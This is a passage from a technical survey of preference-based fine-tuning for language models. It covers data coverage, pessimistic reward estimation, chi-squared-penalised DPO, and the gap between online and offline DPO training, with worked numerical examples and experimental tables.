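In the running example at β = 0.25, V is 0.89. For C the equation is 2 − 0.89 = 0.25 × log(0.84/0.01), which holds up to rounding. Richemond and colleagues prove that the true V and the best policy are the only solution if the data include every response the reference model can give. If C is missing, the ratings of A and B give two equations for three unknowns, and DRO has the same gap as DPO. If each prompt has a single rating, the network for V could also learn the ratings themselves, which would bring the loss to zero while the policy stayed where it started. Only generalisation from one prompt to another prevents this.

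Richemond and colleagues tested DRO on T5 models of 770 million and 3 billion parameters, using UltraFeedback, a public set of rated responses. With the language model PaLM 2 as judge, DRO's responses beat those of KTO, a method for thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, in 63.4% of comparisons at the smaller size and 57.5% at the larger. The test favoured DRO in two ways. DRO used the numerical ratings, while KTO used only whether each rating was above the average of its batch. Several rated responses could also share a prompt, which is rare in the user logs DRO was designed for. The researchers describe the study as limited in tasks and scale.

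## Caution about responses the data do not cover

All of these offline methods depend on the data's coverage, which theorists measure with a *coverage coefficient*. For data drawn from the reference model, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, define the coefficient of a policy π as

$$C^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

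The coefficient equals 1 for the reference model and grows as π puts more probability on responses that the reference model seldom gives. In the running example, the optimal policy has a coefficient of 1.4 at β = 1 and 70 at β = 0.25. A policy that always gave C, which the reference model gives 1% of the time, would have a coefficient of 100. The number of comparisons a team needs to estimate a policy's reward to a given accuracy is roughly proportional to the coefficient, so the policy at β = 0.25 requires about fifty times as many as the one at β = 1.

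*All-policy coverage* requires a small coefficient for every policy that training could produce, while *single-policy coverage* requires it only for one good policy that the learner hopes to match. If a reference language model gives each token of a 20-token response a probability of one half, a policy that always writes that response has a coefficient of about a million. No dataset covers all such policies, so single-policy coverage is a much more reasonable requirement for language models.

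Ratios of probabilities can exaggerate the difficulty caused by limited coverage, because reward models generalise. Jiang and Xie show that if the quantity to be learned depends linearly on a set of features, the data need to cover only the relevant features. A reward model may then score a response correctly even if nothing in the data is worded like it.

### Why pessimism needs less coverage

Suppose a team has 50 comparisons in which A appears 90 times, B nine times and C once. In this version of the example, C is a bad response, with a true reward of −1, but it won its only comparison by luck. Under the Bradley-Terry model, C would beat A 27% of the time. A single win would push C's estimated reward up without limit, so the team caps estimates at 2. The last column of the table subtracts a penalty of 2/√n, where n is the number of times the response appears.

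| Response | Times seen | True reward | Estimated reward | Estimate minus 2/√n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 0 | 0 | −0.21 |
| B | 9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.23 |
| C | 1 | −1 | 2 | 0 |

A learner that trusts the plain estimates picks C and gets a reward of −1. A pessimistic learner picks B and gets 1.

Jiang and Xie give a short proof that explains the advantage. Let R(a) be the true reward of response a and R⁻(a) its lower bound, the estimate minus the penalty. Let a\* be the best response and â the one with the highest lower bound. If the lower bounds hold, then

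$$R(a^*) - R(\hat a) \;\le\; R(a^*) - R^-(\hat a) \;\le\; R(a^*) - R^-(a^*)$$

The first step holds because â's true reward is at least its lower bound, and the second because no response has a higher lower bound than â. The loss is therefore at most the uncertainty about the best response, which here is 1 − 0.23 = 0.77. This bound does not depend on errors about other responses. A single badly overestimated response can mislead a learner that uses plain estimates, so such a learner needs all-policy coverage, while a pessimistic learner needs only single-policy coverage.

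The learner's choice depends on the size of the penalty. C's lower bound of 0 is still above its true reward of −1, and the learner avoided C only because B's bound was a little higher. With a penalty of 1/√n it would have picked C, and with 4/√n it would have picked A, the bland answer. Caution also loses reward when the rare response is good. If C's true reward had been 2, as in the original example, the pessimistic learner would still have picked B from the same data and received 1 less than C would have given. The learner could tell the two cases apart only with more comparisons involving C.

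### Lowering uncertain rewards

A language model's responses seldom repeat, so counting appearances does not work. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, count features instead. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features φ, such as the outputs of a language model's last hidden layer, and fit the weights θ̂ to the comparisons. They then choose the policy with the highest value of

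$$\hat J(\pi) = (\bar\phi_\pi - v)^{\top}\hat\theta \;-\; c\,\left\|(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1/2}(\bar\phi_\pi - v)\right\|_2$$

Here φ̄_π is the average feature vector of the policy's responses, and c sets the width of the confidence region. The matrix Σ measures how much the features of compared responses differed in each direction, and λ is a small constant that keeps the matrix invertible. The first term is the estimated reward. The second is large if the policy's responses stand out in features on which the compared responses seldom differed.

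Without the vector v, the penalty could grow without bound for a feature that has the same value in every response, because comparisons give no information about that feature's weight. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as v.

Zhu and colleagues also prove that caution can be essential. In a problem with four responses, choosing the response with the highest plain estimate loses at least 0.1 in expected reward, however many comparisons the team collects. The pessimistic version's loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. Their experiments use simulated data, and the formula does not carry over directly to a reward model whose features change during training. For that case, they point to the KL penalty that Ouyang and colleagues used, which also keeps the policy near the data. They describe their own analysis as a theoretical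 rationale for this penalty.

*Reward-model ensembles* are easier to apply to neural networks. A team trains several reward models, for example from different random seeds, and treats disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. The cautious score is either the lowest of the K scores or their mean less a multiple of their standard deviation:

$$\min_{k} r_k(x,y) \qquad\text{or}\qquad \bar r(x,y) - \lambda\,\mathrm{sd}_k\big(r_k(x,y)\big)$$

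If three models score C at 3.5, 2.0 and 0.5 and B at 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8, C has the higher mean but B has the higher minimum. The weakness is that models trained on the same comparisons can make the same mistake. If all three learned from C's lucky win, they might agree that C is excellent, and the ensemble would then add no caution at all. (Teams can also use the disagreement to choose which responses to have compared.)

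### Imitating the chosen responses

Adding an imitation term to the DPO loss, which often stops chosen responses from losing probability, can also be derived as a form of pessimism. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, start from a contest between a policy and a reward model. The policy tries to earn as much reward as it can. An adversary picks the reward model, balancing two aims: fitting the comparisons and giving the policy a low reward. Where the comparisons settle the reward, the adversary has little freedom. Where they do not, it can assume the worst. In symbols, with L(r) as the Bradley-Terry loss,

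$$\max_{\pi}\min_{r}\;\Big\{L(r) + \alpha\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big)\Big\}$$

Without the baseline policy π_base, the adversary could lower all rewards together at no cost to the fit.

Liu and colleagues prove that, under some regularity conditions, the order of the maximum and the minimum can be swapped. For a fixed reward, the best policy's reward minus its KL penalty comes to β log Z(x). Putting DPO's expression for the reward, β log(π/π_ref) + β log Z(x), into the baseline term makes the two log Z terms cancel, and all that remains of the bracket, apart from a constant, is −β times the average of log π over the baseline's responses. If the baseline is the chosen responses, the loss becomes

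$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} \;+\; \alpha\beta\;\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{chosen}}\mid x)\big]$$

Liu and colleagues call the method regularized preference optimization (RPO). In the earlier example, where the data compared only A with B, policies that gave C a probability of 0.01, 0.50 or 0.90 had the same DPO loss. The imitation term, which depends on the probability of the chosen response, B, is 0.17, 0.87 and 2.47 for these policies, so it favours the first, which does not raise C's probability. Changing β in DPO would not create this preference. Liu and colleagues point out that β affects only the size of each example's gradient, while the imitation term also changes its direction.

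They retrained two 7-billion-parameter Zephyr chat models, one on UltraFeedback and the other on a smaller mix of preference data. RPO did better than DPO on data like the training set and on two public benchmarks of chat quality, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2.0. The chosen responses also lost much less probability with RPO than with DPO.

An adversarial reward also works for tasks that involve a series of decisions. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, study tasks with H steps and a single judgement at the end. Their algorithm, OPAC, repeatedly finds reward and value functions that fit the data but give the current policy a low value, then shifts the policy towards actions that still have high values under those functions. With n examples, its loss is of order H²√(C/n), where C measures coverage of the best policy alone.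 They prove that OPAC achieves this leading order for both numerical scores and preferences, but they prove only for numerical scores that no method can do better in H and n, apart from logarithmic factors. Having one score instead of a reward at every step adds a factor of H to the loss, so a ten-step task needs about 100 times as many examples to reach the same loss.

### A stronger penalty than KL

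Huang and colleagues reject the idea that the KL penalty supplies enough caution by itself. Their argument starts from how a reward model's errors carry over to a new policy. Let e(y) be the error in the estimated reward of response y. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}|e| = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\,|e|\right] \le \sqrt{C^{\pi}}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^2]}$$

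Training on the reference model's responses makes the last factor small, but a large coverage coefficient C^π can still make the product large. A cautious penalty should therefore grow with C^π. The χ²-divergence does, since C^π is 1 plus twice that divergence. The KL divergence averages only the logarithm of the probability ratio in C^π. For a policy that always gives C, the ratio is 100, so the KL divergence is only 4.6 while the coverage coefficient is 100.

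χPO, the method that Huang and colleagues propose, charges for both divergences. The change to DPO takes one line. Wherever DPO has log(π/π_ref), χPO uses

$$\phi\!\left(\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right) = \frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} + \log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}$$

The added ratio comes from the χ² penalty. The logarithm is still needed because the best policy under a χ² penalty alone can give some responses zero probability, and DPO's method of inferring rewards from probabilities then fails. If rewards span a range R, the best policy under the combined penalty can make a response more likely by a factor of at most about 1 + R/β, compared with exp(R/β) under a KL penalty alone. With R = 2 and β = 0.25, those limits are 9 and about 3,000.

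The next table shows how the best policy under each penalty performs in the lucky win example. Each policy is chosen using the estimated rewards of 0, 0.9 and 2, then scored with the true rewards of 0, 1 and −1.

| β | KL: share given to C | KL: true average reward | χPO: share given to C | χPO: true average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 0.12 | 2% | 0.11 |
| 0.25 | 88% | −0.78 | 7% | 0.20 |
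| 0.07 | 100% | −1.00 | 23% | 0.49 |

With a KL penalty, no value of β raises the average much above 0.12, because any β small enough to strongly favour B favours C even more. With the χPO penalty, lowering β can shift probability towards B before C dominates, though C would still dominate if β were close enough to zero.

Huang and colleagues prove a general version with four responses and n comparisons. The reference model gives a safe response, with reward 0.5, half the time. Two rare responses, one with reward 1 and the other with reward 0, each have probability 1/(2n). The fourth response has reward 0. For large n, there is about a 13.5% chance that neither rare response appears in the data, and the fitted reward may then favour the wrong one. At β = 1/(2 log n), the KL-penalised policy then gives the bad rare response about half the time and loses about 0.25 compared with always giving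 the safe one. Smaller values of β increase the loss. A larger n does not help, because the rare responses become rarer as n grows. With β proportional to 1/√n, χPO's loss shrinks like 1/√n. A more elaborate construction extends DPO's failure to every β.

DPO with an imitation term can fail on the same problem. The two candidate rewards lead to mirror-image policies, and the imitation term, averaged over the reference model's responses, is equal for both. A blend of the two policies would score better on that term and get about as much reward as the safe response, but the learner can choose only between the two originals. Earlier guarantees for this loss assume that any blend of two allowed policies is also allowed, which is not true of neural networks with a fixed architecture. This objection applies to the guarantee and does not cancel the gains that Liu and colleagues measured.

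The guarantee for χPO needs only single-policy coverage. The method's loss against any chosen policy π\* is of order √(C^{π\*}/n), times a factor that grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. This rate requires a β suited to π\*, and Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to find the best value from data. A default β that does not depend on π\* still works, but the loss then grows with C^{π\*} instead of its square root. Long responses also cause numerical difficulty. If each of 200 tokens becomes 5% more likely, the probability ratio is about 17,000, and χPO has to clip the difference between the two responses' terms. The case for χPO is mainly theoretical, since the experiments compare it with DPO on only one task, summarising Reddit posts.

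### When the plain estimate is enough

Wu and colleagues appear to reach the opposite conclusion. They fit a reward to the comparisons by maximum likelihood, insert it unchanged into the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, and prove that this works without pessimism. The method needs on the order of 1/ε comparisons to come within ε of the best possible value. Pessimistic guarantees, such as those Zhu and colleagues and Huang and colleagues prove, require on the order of 1/ε². At ε = 0.01, that means 100 comparisons instead of 10,000, ignoring constants.

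The faster rate comes from the KL penalty, which makes the objective smooth, so small errors near the optimum reduce it very little. Wu and colleagues show that the shortfall is at most 1/β times the *squared* error of the estimated reward, averaged over a policy between the estimated optimum and the true one. Squared error falls in proportion to 1/n. Without the penalty, the learner picks the top-scoring response, a small error can change which response that is, and the shortfall falls no faster than 1/√n. The failure that Zhu and colleagues prove is for this kind of learner, without a KL penalty.

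The coverage condition is also weaker than it sounds. The single policy that the data must cover is the reference model, which is automatic when the responses come from it. Covering it also covers every candidate for the best policy, at a price that depends on exp(1/β), the limit on how far a candidate's probabilities can move from the reference model's. Under the Bradley-Terry model with rewards between 0 and 1, the number of comparisons in the theorem is

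$$\frac{6}{\beta}\,e^{2/\beta+1}\cdot\frac{C\,\log(N/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

where C measures how well the data cover the reference model, N is the number of candidate reward functions and δ is the allowed chance of failure. The part that depends on β is about 120 at β = 1, about 190,000 at β = 0.25 and about 80 billion at β = 0.1. Reducing β from 1 to 0.25 therefore multiplies the requirement by about 1,600, which is more than the hundredfold saving from the better rate at ε = 0.01.

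Both sets of results can be true because β limits how far the policy can move. With a fixed, fairly large β, the policy cannot move far enough to exploit a bad estimate. It can if β is small, and the 1/ε rate may then begin only after an impractical number of comparisons. The lucky win follows the same pattern, since the KL-penalised policy using the plain estimates falls short of the best achievable objective by 0.13 at β = 1 and by 2.2 at β = 0.25.

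The two groups also measure success differently. Wu and colleagues count the KL penalty as part of the goal, while Huang and colleagues compare true rewards alone. The policy that is best with the penalty included can earn less reward than a comparison policy, by up to β times the comparison policy's KL divergence from the reference model. Suppose the comparison policy always gives a response that the reference model gives 9% of the time, so its divergence is 2.4. Guaranteeing a reward within 0.1 of that policy's would require a β of about 0.04, and exp(2/β) would then exceed 10²⁰.

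A team that keeps β large and draws its data from the reference model therefore has little to gain from pessimism, and can skip the extra optimisation that pessimistic methods often require. The case for pessimism is strongest when β is small or the responses came from a different model. Wu and colleagues leave open whether the exponential factor is necessary or only a product of their proof. Their simulations do not settle this, because they use β = 1 and test only online tuning, for which the paper has a similar theorem.

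## Fixed, periodic or fresh data

Pessimism handles poor coverage by keeping the policy near responses that the data cover well. A team that can still generate responses and have them judged can also collect more data from the model as tuning changes it. The team might tune on one fixed set, pause occasionally to collect a new batch, or sample new responses at every step.

In the running example, only about 20 of 1,000 pairs sampled from the reference model compare the best response, C, with another response. If the team tunes on those pairs and reaches the optimal policy at β = 1, which produces C 6% of the time, 1,000 new pairs sampled from that policy will contain about 114 such comparisons.

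The experiments in this section use a model to judge responses during training. If that model learned only from the original comparisons, its labels for new responses add no information about what people prefer. Online tuning still usually beats offline tuning in this case, and researchers disagree about why.

### A matched comparison

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, ran an experiment that much of the later work tries to explain. They used four public datasets of human preferences: one each for summaries, helpful answers and harmless answers, and one of side-by-side comparisons from Chatbot Arena. For a fixed standard of quality, they trained an 11-billion-parameter preference model on the human labels, treated its judgements as the truth, and relabelled the data with it.

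The offline runs trained a policy of 770 million parameters directly on the relabelled pairs. The online runs first fitted a preference model of the same size to those pairs, then used it to judge pairs that the current policy generated. Both used the IPO loss. Tang and colleagues compared the policies at equal KL divergence from the starting model, so that neither method had an advantage from moving further from it. They tried many settings for the offline runs and only one for the online runs, which should have favoured offline training.

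The online runs still reached a higher peak win rate on all four datasets, and they generally did better at any given divergence. The gap was wider for summaries and helpful answers than for the other two datasets. Both methods eventually over-optimised. The comparison does not adjust for the extra computation that online runs need to train a preference model and generate responses throughout.

### Explanations that fell short

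Tang and colleagues tested whether online runs do better because they train on a wider range of responses. They saved every pair from an online run, 128,000 in total (32 pairs a step for 4,000 steps). Offline training on these pairs in their original order would repeat the online run update for update. When they shuffled the pairs, most of the advantage disappeared, except on the Chatbot Arena data. The dataset therefore had to contain the right responses, and the policy had to train on them while it was likely to generate them.

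That result depends partly on the loss. Tang and colleagues also tried a simpler loss that imitates the better response in each pair and ignores the worse one. With this loss, training on the shuffled data did about as well as online training. Larger policies also made better use of the shuffled data on two of the three tasks tested. Coverage therefore explains more of the gap in some set-ups than in others.

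Better responses did not close the gap either. The researchers generated both sides of each pair with a policy that had finished online training, and labelled the pairs with the 11-billion-parameter model. Offline training on these pairs barely improved the starting model. This may be because, as in the running example, a well-tuned policy mostly writes versions of C, and comparing these with each other does not teach the starting model to prefer C to A, which it still writes 90% of the time.

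Further tests fit this account. Offline training worked better when at least one response in each pair came from the starting model, while making the two responses more different did not help by itself. A team that can collect only one batch should therefore draw at least one response in each pair from the model it will tune.

Tang and colleagues then asked whether offline policies write worse responses because they are worse at telling which of two responses is better. The offline policies picked the preferred response in at most about 70% of the training pairs, compared with 70% to 90% for separate preference models. But a policy's accuracy at this task did not predict how well it wrote. The online policies scored slightly below 50% on the original pairs and still wrote better responses than the offline policies.

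The gap persisted on most datasets with the imitation loss and narrowed only slowly as policies grew to 11 billion parameters. Tang and colleagues concluded that sampling from the current policy is itself important. This fits the result well, but the mechanism remains unclear because the labels in their online runs came from a model fitted to the same data.

### Controlling drift with unlabelled responses

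*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) attributes part of the gap to the KL penalty. In classical RLHF, the penalty constrains the policy on the responses it currently generates, while in DPO it does so only on recorded responses.

DPO can shift probability to other responses even when its implicit rewards are almost exactly right. Suppose the reference model only ever gives two responses, and at β = 0.25 the implicit rewards of both are 0.05 too low. The difference between them is still correct, so the DPO loss is as low as it can be. But each response has only exp(−0.05/0.25), or 82%, of the probability it should have, and the remaining 18% goes to a third response. The KL divergence from the reference model is then infinite, because the reference model gives that response zero probability. A real language model gives every response some probability, so the divergence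 would be finite but could still be large.

RLHF avoids this if the reward model's scores are bounded. Let the scores lie between −R and R. The RLHF policy must do at least as well on the penalised objective as the reference model, which pays no penalty, so

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\hat r]
\quad\Longrightarrow\quad
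\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\;\le\;\frac{2R}{\beta}$$

The rewards 0, 1 and 2 in the running example are equivalent to −1, 0 and 1, so at β = 0.25 the divergence cannot exceed 8. (The optimal policy's is 3.67.)

Song and colleagues use this bound to prove that RLHF needs the data to cover only policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model. DPO needs the data to cover every policy. In both cases the shortfall is at most of order C√ε, where ε is the average squared error of the learned reward on the reference model's responses and C is the largest probability ratio among the policies that need covering. C is never larger for RLHF than for DPO and can be much smaller, though a modest KL divergence does not guarantee that.

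The theorem suggests a cheap repair, which Song and colleagues call hybrid preference optimization (HyPO). It minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\text{recorded pairs})\;+\;\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

and estimates the second term on new responses from the current policy. Nobody has to judge these responses, because the penalty needs only the probabilities that the two models give them. HyPO therefore needs no reward model, although it does need to generate text during training.

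| Task and model | Measure | DPO | HyPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, 1.4 billion parameters | GPT-4 win rate | 42.2% | 46.4% |
| | KL from reference | 44.9 | 27.1 |
| Reddit summaries, 2.8 billion parameters | GPT-4 win rate | 44.4% | 50.5% |
| | KL from reference | 69.0 | 49.0 |
| General chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| | MT-Bench average | 7.75 | 8.09 |

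In the chat experiment, HyPO mostly prevented a drop in the score on one benchmark, MT-Bench, since the model had scored 8.10 before any tuning. The researchers trained only the last four layers to save computing.

Better control of drift cannot be the whole explanation. HyPO's summaries still had a lower win rate than PPO's, and Song and colleagues suggest that a separate reward model may generalise better. In the matched comparison, Tang and colleagues also found a gap between policies with the same KL divergence.

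### Judging may be easier than writing

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) first prove that DPO and RLHF arrive at the same policy if DPO's implicit reward and RLHF's separate reward model can represent exactly the same rewards, and training finds the exact optimum in both cases. Under these conditions there should be no gap between the two methods, regardless of how many comparisons there are or how well they cover the possible responses.

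The researchers then designed an experiment that closely matched those assumptions. They used Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, and each reward model was a copy of the policy's starting checkpoint with one extra layer. In the online runs, the policy wrote 25 summaries per post, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained on the best and worst. The offline runs used DPO on the original human comparisons, with the same settings and number of updates. With GPT-4o as judge, online DPO beat offline DPO by 10 to 12 percentage points at every dataset size tried. A round of online DPO also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, without new human data.

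Swamy and colleagues varied this experiment to test other explanations. If redundant examples simply made optimisation easier, adding more should help, but nearly tripling the number of prompts barely changed the win rate. Reward models also kept their advantage when all the comparisons came from one model, which they should not have done if the advantage came from making better use of varied data.

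Their own explanation is that learning to judge summaries takes less data than learning to write them. They compare this with a maze, where checking a route requires only seeing that it reaches the goal without crossing a wall, while finding one requires knowing the right direction at every cell. Fitting a reward model first would steer training towards simple rules for judging. The policy search would then cover only policies that are best under some simple rule, while DPO searches among all policies from the start.

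Several results fit this account. Reward models much smaller than the policy picked the best of many summaries about as well as reward models the same size as the policy, which suggests that judging summaries is relatively simple. Separate reward models also predicted held-out judgements better than DPO's implicit reward. When Zhang and colleagues randomly flipped preference labels, DPO's implicit reward could memorise the flipped labels, but a separate reward model built on the same network could not.

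Swamy and colleagues also tested two tasks where judging should be about as hard as writing. In the first, the model wrote two-word summaries, and online training improved the win rate by only about 1 percentage point. In the second, they scored summaries by ROUGE-L, which measures how many words of a human-written summary appear in the same order. Judging by this score requires knowing the human summary, and a writer who knows it can copy it. Online training brought no improvement on this task. A second pass of offline DPO helped slightly, so the policy had not reached its limit.

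These tests support the explanation but do not rule out others. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than full-length ones, so a dataset also covers them much better. A reward model that would need to memorise human summaries may be inaccurate on new responses, in which case online training would fail under most explanations.

In a controlled experiment by Zhang and colleagues, offline DPO had an average win rate of 63.3%, and iterative DPO reached 72.7% in its third round. DP3O, their offline method with a separate preference model, scored 68.0%. This suggests that a separate preference model can close about half of the gap without new responses.

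### How one batch improves the next

The judges discussed so far add no information beyond the original comparisons. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) analyse the case where every batch brings new judgements that follow the true preferences. In each round, the current policy generates pairs of responses, the judge compares them, and DPO fits a new policy to that batch. The method does not explicitly encourage unusual responses.

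Their argument is that a better policy collects better data. Let r be the distance between the current policy's parameters and those of the best policy. Let C(r) be the worst coverage coefficient for any policy within that distance, using a version of coverage based on the features of responses. Leaving out constants and logarithms, a batch of n comparisons reduces the distance to

$$r_{\text{next}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{C(r)}{n}}$$

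If the first batch is large enough to reduce r, it also reduces C(r), so a second batch of the same size gives a more accurate policy. The table applies the formula, starting at a distance of 3 with 400 comparisons per round, and uses Kim and colleagues' general upper bound on coverage, C(r) = exp(2r).

| Round | Total comparisons | Coverage coefficient before the round | Distance after the round |
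|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 403 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 800 | 7.5 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 1,200 | 1.3 | 0.06 |

If the team instead drew all 1,200 pairs from the starting model, the coefficient would stay at 403 and the distance would be 0.58. The team would need about 123,000 comparisons from that model to bring the distance down to 0.06.

Kim and colleagues prove a general version of this result for policies whose log-probabilities depend linearly on known features. To bring the distance down to ε, an offline method needs at least on the order of C/ε² comparisons in the worst case, where C is the coverage coefficient at the start. The on-policy method needs about C·ln(1/ε) while coverage is the obstacle. Its full requirement, up to constants and logarithmic factors, is

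$$\max\left(\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\; C\ln\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

where R limits how far the best policy can be from the start. With C = 10,000, R = 5 and ε = 0.1, the formulas give a million comparisons offline and about 39,000 on-policy. At ε = 0.01, they give 100 million and 250,000. High precision is still expensive on-policy, but the team no longer pays for it C times over.

The first batch must still contain on the order of C comparisons. If the starting model almost never writes the best kind of response, the first rounds may not find it, leaving later rounds no improvement to build on. Exploration bonuses are meant to reduce the number of comparisons needed in the first batch.

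Under a somewhat stronger assumption about how coverage changes with distance, the theory's best schedule starts with a large batch, shrinks the batches as coverage improves, and ends with another large one for precision. Kim and colleagues also propose drawing half of each batch from the current policy and half from a fixed set of responses chosen in advance to have varied features. In theory, this removes the dependence on starting coverage and needs only two rounds. However, choosing the fixed set requires a separate calculation for every prompt, and they leave open how to avoid this.

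Their experiments compare fresh and fixed responses, all labelled by the same fixed reward model. On Reddit summaries, they ran five rounds of on-policy DPO with a model of about 1.4 billion parameters, and five passes of off-policy DPO over the data from the first round. The on-policy model kept improving, while the off-policy model levelled off early and began to get worse after its first pass.

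The general chat experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, tuned on prompts from UltraFeedback. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 32.0% before tuning and 41.3% after three passes of off-policy DPO. On-policy DPO reached 39.8%, 43.2% and 45.4% in its three rounds, so it was slightly worse than three off-policy passes after one round and better from the second round on. These results match the predicted direction but do not test the predicted rates, since the judge was a learned reward model and the measure was a benchmark score.

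The explanations apply to different situations. If a team buys new human judgements of each batch, Kim and colleagues' argument applies directly, because each batch contains information that the last one lacked. If a reward model trained on the old comparisons scores each batch instead, the benefit has to come from making better use of the information in those comparisons. Swamy and colleagues try to explain this second case.

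### Refreshing every few steps

A team can train on one fixed set of responses, on new responses from the latest model at every step, or on responses from a model that is updated periodically. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested periodic updates in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. They trained one copy of the model and generated responses with another, which they updated to match the first every s training steps. Training is fully online when s = 1 and offline when the generating copy never changes.

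The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, tuned on 1,000 prompts from real conversations with ChatGPT. An existing reward model scored the responses, and DPO trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring response to each prompt. The offline runs used the same reward model, so the differences among the DPO runs come from the age of the responses. The table gives scores on two instruction-following benchmarks, each judged by two GPT-4 models.

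| Training | AlpacaEval (GPT-4-1106) | AlpacaEval (GPT-4o) | Arena-Hard (GPT-4-1106) | Arena-Hard (GPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.3 | 32.0 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 39.4 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| DPO, s = 10 | 81.6 | 61.1 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| DPO, s = 5 | 78.7 | 58.5 | 60.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO, s = 1 | 83.1 | 62.8 | 60.1 | 50.4 |
| Online GRPO | 75.2 | 59.1 | 55.0 | 54.3 |

(The paper's own table appears to have two of its column headings swapped. The headings here follow another of its tables, which repeats some of the scores.)

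Updating the generating copy every five or ten steps gave most of the benefit of updating it every step. The clearest exception is the last column, where s = 10 scored 43.0 and online DPO scored 50.4. Online DPO and GRPO were close, with DPO ahead in three columns and GRPO in one. The age of the responses therefore mattered more than the choice between these two algorithms.

How many steps (s) a team can wait between updates depends on the task. In the instruction-following runs, 32 steps made a full pass over the prompts, and training was too unstable at s = 100. On mathematics problems with automatically checkable answers, s = 100 worked well, with 58.9% accuracy on the Math500 benchmark, compared with 53.7% for offline DPO and 58.7% for online DPO. It is therefore sensible to start with several updates per pass and lengthen the interval while watching quality on held-out prompts.

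Longer intervals save time by allowing asynchronous training, in which the machines that generate responses can produce a whole interval's worth in parallel. Lanchantin and colleagues expect this to matter most for large models, which take a lot of compute to sample from, and for agents that take a long time to finish a task.

Tang and colleagues' shuffling experiment also suggests that slightly old responses do little harm. When they shuffled the saved online data a little, the policy did as well as with the original order, and performance fell only when they shuffled the data considerably more. Shuffling does not model delay exactly, because it also moves some responses earlier, and an asynchronous system never has responses from a future policy.

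Another way to reduce generation is to start offline and then switch to online training. Swamy and colleagues' extra online round shows that a reward model can still improve a policy after offline DPO. A team could first tune on its existing comparisons, which requires no sampling. It could then generate new responses from the tuned model, which already writes better responses than the original.

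Repeated tuning also requires choosing a reference model for each round. If the team replaces the reference with the latest policy after each round, the KL penalty restarts from zero and the changes accumulate. In the running example, four exact rounds at β = 1 with a new reference each time give the same policy as one round at β = 0.25. The probability of A falls to 3%, compared with 74% if the team keeps the original reference.

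Kim and colleagues saw signs of this problem with REBEL, a method that fits the policy's log-ratios to differences in reward and uses the previous policy as the reference. Its AlpacaEval score peaked at 43.8% in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth. A version that subtracted part of the reward already reflected in the policy was still improving in the fifth round, when it reached 44.1%. But a fixed reference is not always safer. In Lanchantin and colleagues' mathematics runs, it increased the risk that responses would suddenly become very short and less accurate. A team that updates the reference should consider the number of updates as well as β when deciding how far to let the policy move.

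### When the judge cannot keep up

The usefulness of fresh responses depends on how accurately they are judged. Tang and colleagues found that their preference models became less accurate during online training, as the policy's responses became less like those in the original data. A team can check for this by having people judge a small sample of recent pairs and measuring how often the preference model agrees with them.

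Zhang and colleagues' experiments show how badly repeated tuning can perform with a poor preference model. They flipped some of the labels in the original data, then used the altered data to train both the offline policies and the preference model that guided iterative DPO. The table gives average win rates.

| Share of labels flipped | Offline DPO | Iterative DPO, round 1 | Iterative DPO, round 2 | Iterative DPO, round 3 |
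|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 41.2% | 61.8% | 72.7% |
| 30% | 49.1% | 40.9% | 44.2% | 54.4% |
| 45% | 37.6% | 19.3% | 12.8% | 11.3% |

With 30% label noise, iterative DPO still ended up better than offline DPO. At 45%, where the labels were only slightly more accurate than chance, each new round made the policy worse because the preference model kept rewarding the wrong responses. Offline DPO got worse too, but by less. Real labels are rarely this noisy overall, but a judge can be this unreliable on a particular kind of prompt.

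*When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) raises a similar concern about using a small, weak model to judge a stronger one. The strong model's new responses were unlike the judge's training data. The paper warns that online DPO may then give disappointing results unless the judge is continually updated as the policy changes.

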